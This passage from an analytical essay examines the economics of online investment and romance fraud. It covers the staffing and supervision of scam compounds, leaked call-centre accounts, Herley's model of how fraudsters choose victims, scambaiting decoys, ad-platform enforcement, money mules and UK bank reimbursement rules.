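Companies can promote from their own workforce. An insider told Gressel and colleagues that his team leader urged workers to aim for promotion to team leader or supervisor, which brought better pay and privileges. A division with 260 chat workers needs only a few who can close. Many captives would surely refuse the job or do it badly, but others have good reason to want the freedom that comes with it.

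Call centres also train closers from fairly ordinary recruits. In the Scam Empire leak, Qurium found closers aged 20 to 30 who seemed to have no trading experience and often began the day by reading Investopedia, a financial reference site. Senior staff coached new closers through live calls, and someone more senior took over when a victim became angry or stopped paying. This suggests that a competent closer takes months to train, and that very good closers are rarer, so call centres move them to the cases that need them.

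A call-centre closer also has less time to spare per victim. *Scam empire*, the European Press Prize's copy of OCCRP's main article on the leak, describes a retired Swedish journalist who answered an online advert in October 2023. A junior agent got about $250 from her in one quick call. The closer then made dozens of calls, sometimes several in a day, and within five months of answering the advert she had lost her savings and gone into debt. Halving the junior's work on such a case would save very little time.

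Trusted staff may be worth keeping together even after a company loses its office. The Georgian operation's office appeared to empty when reporters made contact. JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres* reports that the investigative outlet Monitor later watched a new Tbilisi office for six months and recognized several people from the old one. Monitor's footage can't show whether they were closers, but it is consistent with a business rebuilding around people who already know each other.

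### The cost of supervision

Captive workers have little reason to work well. They can type slowly, let a promising victim lose interest or even warn the victim, and a manager will often see only that the victim stopped replying. Companies therefore pay team leaders to monitor the workers, answer their questions and report disobedience to what one insider called the "punishment team". If each team of 12 includes one leader, there is one supervisor for every 11 workers, not counting guards.

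Quotas reduce the work of supervision because a manager can count new contacts without reading every chat. But a frightened worker can meet a quota with people who have no money, so someone still has to check the quality of the conversations.

Rents give a rough idea of what a guarded site costs. Reuters journalists examined records from a captured compound whose managers demanded anti-riot drills, ordered guards to stop people loitering and banned food deliveries that could bring in outsiders. According to DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet that carried the report, the managers charged each tenant several thousand dollars a month. A company with 100 workers that paid $5,000 would spend $50 per worker a month on rent. Some tenants were behind on their rent, so not every fraud company has money to spare. A lower wage bill might pay for growth at companies that are short of money.

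Call centres watch their willing staff closely too. Qurium found that managers recorded calls and screens, logged the minutes spent on each victim and graded agents on their language, sales pitch and pushiness. Applicants took lie-detector tests to expose links to the police. An earlier leak came from a Kyiv call centre that sold investments for a company called Milton Group. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* describes armed guards and constant camera surveillance there. Such controls protect the company from its staff, who could sell its lists of victims or expose it.

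They don't always work. Besides the call-centre leaks, a man forced to work in a Laos compound secretly contacted Andy Greenberg, a senior writer at WIRED, and offered him documents from inside, according to WBUR's *How a whistleblower risked his life to reveal the inner workings* (2026). The Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound* quotes his first email, sent from the compound, in which he said he wanted to help shut the operation down. The internet access that captives are given to defraud strangers also lets them contact journalists.

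Turnover adds to the cost of training. If training takes three weeks, it uses about 12% of the time of a worker who leaves after six months, but only about 4% of an 18-month contract like the one the Bangladeshi worker had to sign. Captivity saves training costs as well as wages, although an injured or exhausted worker may not last the full term.

Language divides the workforce into smaller pools. The Georgian call centres had German, English, Spanish and Russian desks. A closer who speaks only Spanish can't work the German desk, so a company can be short of closers on one desk while those on another sit idle. But fluency may matter less than this suggests. The Swedish retiree's closer posed as a British adviser, and his accent was strong enough that she asked about it, but she still sent him money. Translation software has already loosened the language constraint in compounds.

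A company that replaced chat workers with software would need fewer team leaders, guards, beds and training sessions, so it would save more than the workers' wages. It would still need someone to check the software's messages to victims.

### What the call centres' accounts show

The Scam Empire records allow a rough version of the price test because they include staff numbers, takings and some costs. According to Qurium, the Georgian operation had about 85 employees in April 2024, including the back office, and the Israeli and European operation had at least 480 in August 2023. The Georgian operation took $35.3 million in 34 months, or about $147,000 per employee per year. The larger operation took $247 million in four years, or at most about $129,000 per employee per year. Both estimates assume that staff numbers stayed near the recorded level.

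These sums are far above ordinary wages in Georgia, where the average income is about $9,000 a year. If another employee at that wage would have brought in anything close to the $147,000 average, the company would have had reason to hire many more. Either suitable people were hard to find, or an extra employee would have brought in far less because leads, closers or payment channels were already stretched.

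The best agents' high pay suggests that they were hard to find. The European Press Prize article reports that high performers earned more than $20,000 in some months, about 27 times the average income, with bonuses that depended on how much they took from victims. The reward for one particularly lucrative swindle was a Rolex. Paying four agents $20,000 each for a month would have cost the company more than paying all 85 employees the average income.

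Targets were similarly steep. According to Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia*, one team of seven agents had to bring in $420,000 in a month, or $60,000 each. The team made up 8% of the operation's staff, but its target was about 40% of the operation's average monthly takings. The team may have missed the target, but managers evidently expected a few people to produce much of the income.

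High pay is good evidence that strong closers are scarce, though it has other explanations. A bonus tied to takings makes agents push harder and discourages them from leaving and taking the company's victims with them. The records would be stronger evidence of scarcity if they showed call centres bidding against one another for the same agents.

The other large costs are marketing and payment services. The leaked records report each as a share of a different total, so the percentages below can't be added directly.

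| Cost | What the records show | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | At least 10% of takings (Qurium) | The share varies greatly between units |
| Payment providers | Fees of 10% to 17% (OCCRP) | Some victims paid by other routes |
| Salaries | Almost a third of $17 million in head-office payments (amaBhungane) | Wages as a share of takings |
| Withdrawals by victims | 2% of deposits (Qurium) | Licensed brands paid back about 10% |

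Marketing costs at least 10% of takings, and a share as high as 20% seems plausible. Qurium traced at least $11 million to marketers in a single year, about 18% of the larger operation's average annual takings. The marketers' usual fee of about $1,000 per depositing victim is a smaller share, around 11% of the $9,100 that the average victim lost. The fee is higher for victims in richer countries, reaching $1,350 for a Canadian. Financial Mirror, a Cypriot newspaper, reports that some marketing firms made millions of euros a year from this work.

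One South African unit appears to have spent far more. amaBhungane traced $7.5 million, or 60% of the unit's deposits in 2024, from one of its cryptocurrency wallets to the network's marketing company. The unit's director claimed to have spent nearly $2 million on advertising, or about 17% of deposits. amaBhungane notes that the unit may have been paying for the whole syndicate's adverts, or for something besides advertising, so the 60% is a poor guide to normal costs.

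The payment providers' fees that OCCRP found were well above what a mainstream provider charges an honest business, but high fees alone don't show that call centres couldn't get enough payment processing.

Salaries are the hardest cost to estimate. The head-office report that amaBhungane examined covers central costs to which the units contributed, so it can't be used to calculate callers' pay as a share of the money stolen. Based on the Georgian figures, all 85 employees would have cost roughly $64,000 a month at the average income, or 6% of takings. Junior agents who speak foreign languages probably earn more than the average, but they were only part of the staff. Replacing all the junior agents with software would therefore have saved the company perhaps a few percent of what it stole, less than it paid marketers or payment providers.

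The marketers' fee also limits how much a call centre can gain from more persuasive conversation. The company owes marketers about $1,000 for each lead who makes a first deposit, but that deposit is only about $250, so the company loses $750 unless a closer persuades the lead to deposit more. If software persuaded 100 extra leads to deposit in a month when the closers were already fully occupied, the company would take in $25,000, owe marketers $100,000 and lose $75,000. Marketers might accept a lower fee once deposits became easier to win, but the company would still need more closers to profit from the extra leads.

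A compound that finds its own victims pays no such fee. It spends mostly on chat labor to prepare each additional victim, so cheaper chat would give it a stronger reason to expand, up to the number of victims its closers could handle.

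## Finding victims worth the effort

Fraudsters can message a stranger for a fraction of a cent. Very few of the people they message both have savings and will talk to a stranger and eventually send money, and fraudsters can't find these few without spending time on many who won't pay. Cheaper conversation lowers the cost of that time, so fraudsters can find more victims even without contacting anyone new.

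### How operations reach people

Advertising reaches the most people for the least work. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Reuters found the estimate in internal documents and reported it in stories collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, or roughly $1.30 per thousand ads shown.

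Replies are cheap too. In November 2025 Horwitz tested Meta's rules with ads that offered a 10% weekly return, on a budget of about $300. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries, at about $8 each. Call centres pay marketers the equivalent of about $70 per registered lead (a $1,000 fee for each depositor, spread over 14 leads). The gap probably reflects the marketers' profit, inquirers who never register, and the higher price of ads in rich countries (Horwitz's also ran in India and Brazil).

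Bans only weakly limit fraudulent advertisers. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If they were less certain but still judged fraud likely, Meta charged the advertiser more in its ad auctions. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged it at least eight times, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. Replacing a lost account was cheap, since intermediaries charged Horwitz $30 or less to set one up, plus a commission.

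Chat workers can also approach people directly from fake profiles, which costs nothing per message but uses up accounts. Meta counted another 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid ads, such as fake dating profiles and free classified listings. Platforms respond by banning accounts and restricting the devices behind them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found more discussion from January 2026 of phone farms as a way around those restrictions. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*, reports an estimate by the security vendor Human Security that $2,790 a month is enough to run a scam operation from an off-the-shelf farm. The vendor has a commercial interest in the threat, but even if the true cost were several times higher, the money taken from one victim on the scale of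 the Jinbei scheme would cover months of it.

Phones and phone numbers are a nuisance for anyone who runs many identities. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system that poses as victims to study fraudsters. Its 37 invented people had to share WhatsApp accounts, so the researchers chose gender-neutral first names, such as Alex and Casey, that several personas could use.

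A stolen account avoids some of these problems and comes with friends who already trust its owner. After someone hijacked the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter in 2024, at least five of her military contacts lost money to a fake cryptocurrency investment, one of them C$40,000. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. That fits a 2023 estimate by Meta's staff that users filed 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

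Bulk email and text messages cost almost nothing to send, but filters stop many of them. Spokoyny and colleagues argue that better filters and warier users have pushed some fraudsters away from mass lures, which usually take less than $2,000 per victim, and towards spending weeks building trust. Buying contact lists doesn't get messages past the filters, and the lists vary greatly in quality. A company can learn little about who will pay from millions of raw phone numbers. It can learn much more from a list of people who have paid a fraudster before, although many of them have no money left.

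### Herley's model of whom to pursue

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out the economics of this problem. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers a population of N people, of whom a share d are viable, meaning that they will yield money if a fraudster pursues them. The fraudster gains G, net of costs, from each viable person pursued and loses C on each of the others. If t is the share of viable people the fraudster pursues and f is the share of non-viable people (Herley writes tp and fp), then

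expected profit = N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C].

The fraudster can't see who is viable, only clues such as where people live and work. Herley combines these clues into a score and has the fraudster pursue everyone above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises t, which is good for the fraudster, but also raises f. A prospect with probability p of being viable is worth pursuing if p·G exceeds (1 − p)·C, which is the same as

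p > C/(G + C).

Pursuing everyone pays only if d itself is above this level. Otherwise the best cutoff is the point at which lowering it slightly would raise t and f in the ratio

dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).

A high ratio means the fraudster should be choosy. The ratio rises when viable victims are rare or when pursuing people who won't pay is expensive relative to the gain.

Herley uses the model to explain why so many fraudsters send emails about fabulous West African fortunes, which most people find ridiculous. Sending the email is nearly free, but corresponding with everyone who answers takes work. A more believable email would attract more people who would eventually pay, but also many who would back out after weeks of correspondence. The absurd story drives the second group away at the start. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% other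 West African countries. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, since fraudsters may simply have copied emails that worked for others.

Unlike scams that screen targets with an absurd email, romance-baiting often starts with something bland, such as a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, even though its conversations take weeks. The likely reason is that one victim can yield tens of thousands of dollars, which pays for many failed attempts. Workers also screen targets themselves in the first few chats.

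### When a wasted conversation costs a tenth as much

Suppose a company can reach 100,000 people, of whom 1% are viable. Pursuing someone costs $100, and each viable person pursued pays $1,000, so the company gains $900 (G) on each of them and loses $100 (C) on each non-viable person it pursues. Herley calculates the most profitable cutoff for these proportions, assuming the company's scores rank a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. At that cutoff, the company pursues 34% of viable people and 1.3% of the others.

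If the cost of a pursuit falls to $10, C is $10 and G rises to $990. On the same curve, the company should then pursue 81.8% of viable people and 18.2% of the others.

| | Pursuit costs $100 | Pursuit costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of payment worth pursuing | 10% | 1% |
| Viable people pursued | 340 | 818 |
| Non-viable people pursued | 1,287 | 18,018 |
| Money taken | $340,000 | $818,000 |
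| Cost of all pursuits | $162,700 | $188,360 |
| Profit | $177,300 | $629,640 |

People with between a 1% and a 10% chance of paying become worth pursuing. The company pursues about 17,200 of them, and 478 pay, or one in 36. At the old cost, it would have spent $1.7 million to take $478,000 from this group. People with less money also become worth pursuing, because a prospect with a 10% chance of paying now has to yield only $100 instead of $1,000.

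Cheaper conversation therefore eases the shortage of victims, even though the number of viable people hasn't changed, because it lets the company screen less strictly. The company holds nearly 12 times as many conversations as before, spends slightly more on them in total, and takes 2.4 times as much money. If it had kept its old screening cutoff, it would have spent less but stolen no more. About two thirds of the extra profit comes from the looser screening.

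The gain is smaller if C includes things software can't make cheaper, such as accounts, phones and ads. Suppose these make up $30 of the original $100, and only the other $70 falls tenfold. A pursuit then costs $37, and on the same curve the company finds about 570 victims instead of 818. The model also has no capacity limits. In this example more than twice as many people reach the point of paying, and a company whose closers were already busy could not handle them all.

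Cheaper conversations also make small operations less likely to run out of money before they find a victim. Herley considers a fraudster who succeeds on average once in every 1,000 attempts, at $20 an attempt. With $10,000 to start, the fraudster has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim, even if the business would be profitable in the long run. At $2 an attempt, the same $10,000 pays for 5,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim falls below 1%. Since criminals find it hard to raise outside capital, this lower risk might matter more to newcomers than the higher average profit.

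Fraudsters can also find more victims by screening better. When the best ratio of dt to df is 100, a fraudster who ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time pursues 5% of viable people, while one who is right 95% of the time pursues 21%. Herley doubted that fraudsters could become this accurate where victims are rare, because they would need many past victims to learn from and each has only his own records. Advertising weakens that argument, because Meta's system shows more scam ads to people who click on them, so a fraudster who buys ads benefits from what the platform has learned about all its users. Marketers who supply many call centres can also compare results across them.

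### Decoys that waste fraudsters' time

Defenders can raise f in the same equation by using decoys, which are non-viable prospects that look viable and so pass the fraudster's screening. Volunteers known as scambaiters have long posed as decoys by hand, and language models now let defenders run many at once.

Spokoyny and colleagues have shown that such decoys can keep a fraudster talking for weeks. Their system, Chatterbox, attracts fraudsters through social media accounts that repost and like other people's posts, then, under human oversight, chats with whoever gets in touch. In one 28-day conversation, a fraudster wrote on Truth Social and took five days to suggest moving to another messaging app. By day 12, the fraudster was urging the invented victim to install a fake trading app. The system is meant to gather transcripts, and the paper doesn't measure how much money its decoys cost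 anyone.

Wasting fraudsters' time is a weaker defence when each pursuit costs them less. In the example above, at $100 a pursuit, pursuing about 1,800 decoys to the end would wipe out the company's profit. At $10 a pursuit, it would take about 63,000, because each decoy costs the company less and the company has more profit to lose. Defenders' costs fall as well, but they would need 35 times as many convincing decoys to have the same effect.

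Decoys can do more lasting damage by getting fraudsters to reveal the bank accounts that receive stolen money, which banks can then close. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) simulate a fraudster who doesn't know whether a contact is a victim or a decoy, updates that belief after each exchange, and decides whether to continue. The fraudster gains 100 points from a payment and loses 5 for each exchange with a decoy. Its average profit falls as decoys become more common, and becomes negative once they make up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts.

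That threshold depends on the chosen point values and would be very hard to reach in practice. Decoys have to make up more than half of the people a fraudster talks to, not of the whole population, but that could still mean millions of conversations.

The simulation is more useful for showing how the cost of conversation affects the fraudster's profit. Cutting the cost of each exchange to an eighth raised average profit per conversation from 29.3 points to 40.1, and the fraudster stopped abandoning suspicious contacts. But because it stayed longer, the share of decoy conversations that exposed an account rose from 22% to 32%, and the fraudster used up its 50 accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying profit per conversation by the number of conversations gives almost the same total in both cases, about 22,000 points.

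In this model, reducing the effort of conversation shortened the campaign and barely raised its profit. That result is largely due to Satyam and colleagues' decision to give the fraudster 50 irreplaceable accounts and the defenders 1,000 email identities. Real fraudsters recruit new mules, so the result applies only to the extent that accounts are hard to replace.

Fraudsters can also get better at spotting decoys. The share of decoy conversations that exposed an account fell from 23% to 2% when only the fraudster improved, and rose to 52% when only the decoys improved. The fraudster's profit changed far less across these cases, so improvements on either side mostly affect how much defenders learn.

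### Advertising platforms as a choke point

If the supply of ads limited fraud, removing many of them should reduce the amount stolen. Meta's documents describe several large removals, but they give figures for ads and user reports, not for losses.

The largest removal involved Chinese advertisers, who sell to people abroad because China blocks Meta's platforms. They brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In the second half of that year, a special team cut the share to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%, according to the Reuters stories in the Pulitzer Prizes collection. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief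 executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

Meta could evidently halve banned advertising within months, but advertisers returned about as quickly once the pressure eased. The company had financial reasons to hold back. In late 2024 it projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, an estimate Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive". According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspect advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, although Stone said this was not a hard limit.

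Meta's own tests in markets such as Taiwan and Singapore, where governments required identity checks on advertisers, found that the checks immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Part of this reduction was displacement, because Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. A staff document from March 2025 acknowledged that the harm would move with the ads.

Taiwan reports a much larger fall. Its digital ministry says that stricter rules over the past year cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of impersonation ads by 94%. These figures come from the ministry that runs the programme, cover only those kinds of ad, and reflect the combined effect of several measures, including a threatened fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, a reporting portal and the government's own ad-scanning software. Still, Taiwan and Singapore were the places where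 Meta's system would not let Horwitz run his test ads.

Counts of visible ads are easy to distort. When Japanese regulators began checking Meta's public ad database, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. Within months those searches turned up fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, but they no longer showed how many remained elsewhere.

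National loss figures give little sign that fewer scam ads have meant less theft. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% worldwide in 18 months. Over roughly the same period, the fraud losses that Americans reported to the Federal Trade Commission rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, and the FBI's count of cyber-enabled losses rose 26% to $20.9 billion, according to Satyam and colleagues. The comparison is loose because losses can come months after the first ad, user reports are a poor measure of how many ads people see, and losses might have risen faster without Meta's efforts. Fraudsters can also switch channels. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms played a part in a third of successful scams in the United States, which means the other two thirds didn't involve them.

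Governments therefore seem able to make fraud more expensive by regulating platforms, and perhaps much rarer in one country. The evidence doesn't show that the supply of ads limits fraud worldwide, because the ads have easily moved to places with weaker rules.

### Rivals and wary victims

When one fraud company succeeds, fewer victims remain for the others. In the example with 100,000 people, suppose a second company starts after the first has finished and judges prospects independently. If a pursuit costs $100, the first company takes money from 340 of the 1,000 viable people and the second from about 170 more. If a pursuit costs $10, the first takes money from 818 and the second from only about 90 more. Cheaper conversation therefore multiplies the first company's victims by 2.4 but the combined total by only 1.8.

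The pool does refill as people retire, inherit money or join new platforms, and translation software lets gangs work in countries where they couldn't before. But wariness lowers d, and Herley shows that this can hurt fraudsters more than proportionately. When the gain is nine times the cost of a wasted pursuit, a tenfold fall in d, from 10% to 1%, cuts the number of victims 24-fold, because the fraudster also has to be choosier about whom to pursue.

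Competition would also shift some of the savings to whoever controls access to victims. Fraudsters bid against one another for ads, and if cheaper conversations with victims make each click worth more, they can all bid more. Marketers could raise their fees for the same reason.

Some forum users say crowding has already begun. Hughes and colleagues, whose data run to July 2026, found romance fraudsters and people who sell sexual chats under a false identity complaining that victims were becoming scarcer. Some said they were losing targets to chatbots, which now offer romance directly. Others blamed OnlyFans, the subscription site where many performers sell content, or said people had seen so much automated text that they now suspected everyone. In commercial fraud, talk of saturation was mostly speculation.

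These complaints come from open forums, where small operators gather and large compounds probably don't discuss their business. People who already make money from a scheme also have reason to tell newcomers that it no longer works. The rise in reported American losses suggests that fraudsters are not running out of victims overall, although it could also mean that they are taking more from each one.

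Crowding seems to be worst in the cheapest and most automated kinds of deception. Some forum users have responded by going back to targeting fewer people and talking to them more personally. One advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more.

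## Receiving money through banks and money mules

A fraud company that has persuaded someone to pay still needs an account to receive the money, and it has to move the money on before a bank freezes it. If such accounts are hard to get, a company that can talk to victims more cheaply could persuade more of them than it can collect from. The argument that receiving and moving money is the bottleneck was first made about theft using stolen passwords, where the thief doesn't have to persuade the account holder to pay.

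### Why a stolen password is not money

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley argued in 2010 that breaking into a bank account is much easier than getting money out of it. They start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if they report it promptly, even if they were careless with a PIN. A dishonest customer could abuse this by moving savings to a second account, reporting a theft and collecting a refund. Banks can afford the rule only if they can usually reverse or trace any transfer that a password alone allows. For transfers they can't reverse, such as a wire abroad, most banks want the customer to appear in person or confirm by phone, which a thief with only a password can't do.

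Money mules get around this. The thief sends the stolen money to the mule's account by a reversible method, and the mule keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example of a $100 theft with a 10% commission, the mule keeps $10 and forwards $90.

| | Before the victim notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$100 | $0 |
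| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$10 | −$90 |
| Thief | +$90 | +$90 |

The thief ends up with $90 of the mule's money. If the mule can't repay it, the bank is left with a debt it may never collect.

A mule's account stays useful only until a victim complains, and moving money through it faster makes the bank suspicious sooner. Florêncio and Herley's follow-up, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most received a single transfer and that each mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen bank passwords, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Using each of a year's passwords once would take roughly 300,000 mules. Cisco estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber the mules available to use them by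 as much as 10,000 to 1. If that was even roughly right, halving password theft would have left thieves with 5,000 passwords for every one they could use, and the amount stolen would not have changed.

### What cheap passwords prove

Florêncio and Herley also infer a shortage of mules from prices. Sellers in underground chat rooms offered bank passwords for 5% of the account balance or less, and one batch with a face value of $10 million was on offer for $500. Florêncio and Herley argue that nobody who could empty those accounts would sell access so cheaply.

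A year earlier, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio had attributed the same prices to cheating by sellers. Buyers in those chat rooms can't tell a working password from a fake one. A buyer who expects nine sellers in ten to cheat will pay at most a tenth of what a working password is worth, so sellers who have working passwords have little reason to offer them. If this explanation is right, passwords would be cheap even if mules were plentiful.

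Both explanations could be true, since cheating lowers the price of a password without lowering its value to a thief who has a mule ready. But we can't tell from the price how much of the discount is due to a shortage of mules. It is also only an asking price, because no published study had observed a completed sale. The comparison of quantities is better evidence, although Cisco's ratio is a security vendor's estimate.

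Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, because Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. In the 2012 blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff largely agreed. Florêncio and Herley had limited their claims to consumers, but they supported those claims with five thefts from small organizations, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million involved. jabenninghoff accepted the criticism that they had chosen only cases where recovery worked.

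The objection refutes the claim that thieves are really robbing the mules, at least for business accounts. It does less to weaken the claim about scarcity, because a thief who robs a business also needs an account to receive the money. But a bank that can leave the loss with its customer has less reason to look for mules, so the number of usable accounts depends partly on who bears the losses from fraud.

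### When the victim makes the payment

In authorized payment fraud, the victim can visit the branch, take the bank's phone call and sign the warning form, none of which the password thief could do. Fraudsters therefore don't need a mule to make the payment irreversible, and Regulation E gives the victim no automatic refund. In the $100 example, if nobody recovers the money, the victim loses the $100 and the mule keeps the $10.

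Victims of this kind of fraud also tend to complain later than victims of password theft, who call the bank when they see an unexplained withdrawal. Someone who believes in an investment may keep paying for months, so the receiving account could last longer and take in more money.

The fraudsters still need that account, often in the victim's own country. *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, a review of research on criminal networks by Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, explains that banks compare each payment with the customer's usual pattern and stop unusual ones. A transfer to a foreign mule stands out, so password thieves recruit mules where their victims live. A deceived customer can insist on an unusual payment, which weakens this check but doesn't remove it. The victim may also pay in cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a mule's bank account.

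How many accounts a gang needs depends heavily on the type of account. The Jinbei scheme took more than $18 million through New York accounts. At just under $10,000 per mule, it would have needed over 1,800 mules, about seven for each victim. At the $300,000 per account that prosecutors allege in the other New York case, which involved shell companies, about 60 accounts would have been enough. Large payments look less odd in a company's account than in a student's. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments started through third-party apps, reports that UK banks also mention fraudsters using business accounts to receive money. A shortage of ordinary mules might therefore do little to limit a gang that can register companies and open accounts for them.

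### Making banks pay for fraud

Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks and payment firms to refund eligible victims of authorized payment fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. This gives a bank that holds a mule's account a direct reason to close it. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires such refunds.

A refund doesn't take the money back from the fraudster. In the $100 example, the banks lose $100, the mule keeps $10 and the fraudster keeps $90. The rule can reduce theft only if it makes banks stop more payments or close more accounts.

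An independent evaluation published in July 2026 found that fraud losses fell after the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced its reimbursement scheme. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), losses to authorized fraud over Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. That implies a drop from roughly £350 million to £275 million.

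In the banks' own figures, by contrast, total authorized losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while unauthorized losses fell 5% to £703.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). The trade body UK Finance attributes the discrepancy to differences in method. The evaluation compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, and UK Finance argues that counting fraud by the date of the payment gives an incomplete picture. Such a count will miss recent payments by victims who haven't yet realized they were deceived, which is a serious gap for a slow fraud like romance-baiting.

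Some of the fraud may also have moved to other kinds of transfer. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank, neither of which the rule covers. It blames increasingly sophisticated AI-driven scams, but fraudsters would also have reason to switch to these transfers if receiving accounts elsewhere became harder to use. The gaps in coverage are large. Banks refunded 89% of the losses the rule covered in its first 15 months, but only 61% of all authorized losses in 2025, according to Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion*.

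Taken at face value, the UK data suggest that pressure on receiving banks cut losses on one route by about a fifth but did not reduce total losses. We would expect this if receiving accounts are hard to replace but other routes remain open. The evaluation compares two periods in which much else changed, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

Closures of mule accounts are harder to interpret. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025. If each mule carried the $10,000 that Krebs found, moving that year's authorized losses would have taken about 77,000 mules, 16% of whom were disrupted. But Krebs's figure is old and American, and gangs would have needed far fewer mules if many carried larger sums. Nobody can say whether the disruptions reduced theft without knowing how quickly gangs replaced the mules they lost.

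### How gangs recruit mules

*Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2019) studied Dutch police files from 14 investigations between 2004 and 2014 into gangs that stole through phishing or malicious software. A gang often used hundreds of mules. Police questioned 211 of them, and 112 admitted helping to cash the stolen money.

Most of the 112 mules had little money. At least 40 were students with part-time jobs, 35 lived on benefits and 58 said they were in debt. Thirteen of the 14 gangs found mules through people they already knew from neighbourhoods, schools and sports clubs. One mule knew his recruiter from playing football against him. The other gang sent mass emails offering work with a financial company. A police officer who applied was told to expect €9,447, keep €473 and forward the rest to two people in Russia.

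Some recruiters had to be persistent. One man said a recruiter contacted him several times a day before he gave up his bank card and PIN, and five mules said they eventually gave in to pressure. But seven volunteered, and 26 belonged to circles where lending out a bank card was normal. The police files suggest that willing mules were fairly common in some neighbourhoods, though finding them still took work. The sample is not representative, since police rarely make mules a priority and many mules refused to talk.

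Mules were paid less than a severe shortage would suggest. The emailed job offered a 5% commission, and one mule described a going rate of €800 to €900 for a card. If thousands of stolen passwords were waiting for each mule, gangs should have bid against one another until mules received most of the money. Pay may have stayed low because mules didn't know what they were worth, or because a huge commission would have made a supposed job look suspicious. Recruiters may also have taken a large cut. In that case, the shortage was of recruiters who could find mules and keep them from running off with the money, and the mule's commission would understate the price of an account.

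Personal recruitment is hard to expand and harder to run from abroad. A company in Cambodia can't recruit in person at a football club in Amsterdam, so it has to work through someone who can. Leukfeldt and colleagues found that even some gangs whose leaders had met online relied on offline contacts to build a network of mules. Others hired specialists who already had mules in several countries. A corrupt bank employee can also raise an account's withdrawal limit, which lets a gang move the same amount through fewer mules.

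Leukfeldt and colleagues call the handling of criminal money a major bottleneck, but they use the word for any logistical problem that criminals have to solve. A gang can therefore have many bottlenecks at once, including ones it solves easily. Many online criminals still want their proceeds in cash, and converting them often leaves a trail. The review shows that cash-out is necessary and, especially for these reasons, troublesome, but not that it limits how much criminals steal. Leukfeldt and colleagues also report that losses to banking malware fell enormously after Dutch banks took several countermeasures, but they don't separate the effect of measures against mules from that of better protection for customers' accounts.

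### What happened when card networks cut sellers off

The best test of a payment bottleneck comes from websites that sold counterfeit medicines and pirated software through spam. These sellers needed merchant accounts, which let a business accept card payments through a bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research by the same group that traced the payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods to three banks. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks. The old bank might also keep the money it had held back to cover refunds, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

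The 2011 finding raised hopes that closing a few accounts would end spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) argued that this was too optimistic, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam didn't sell goods directly.

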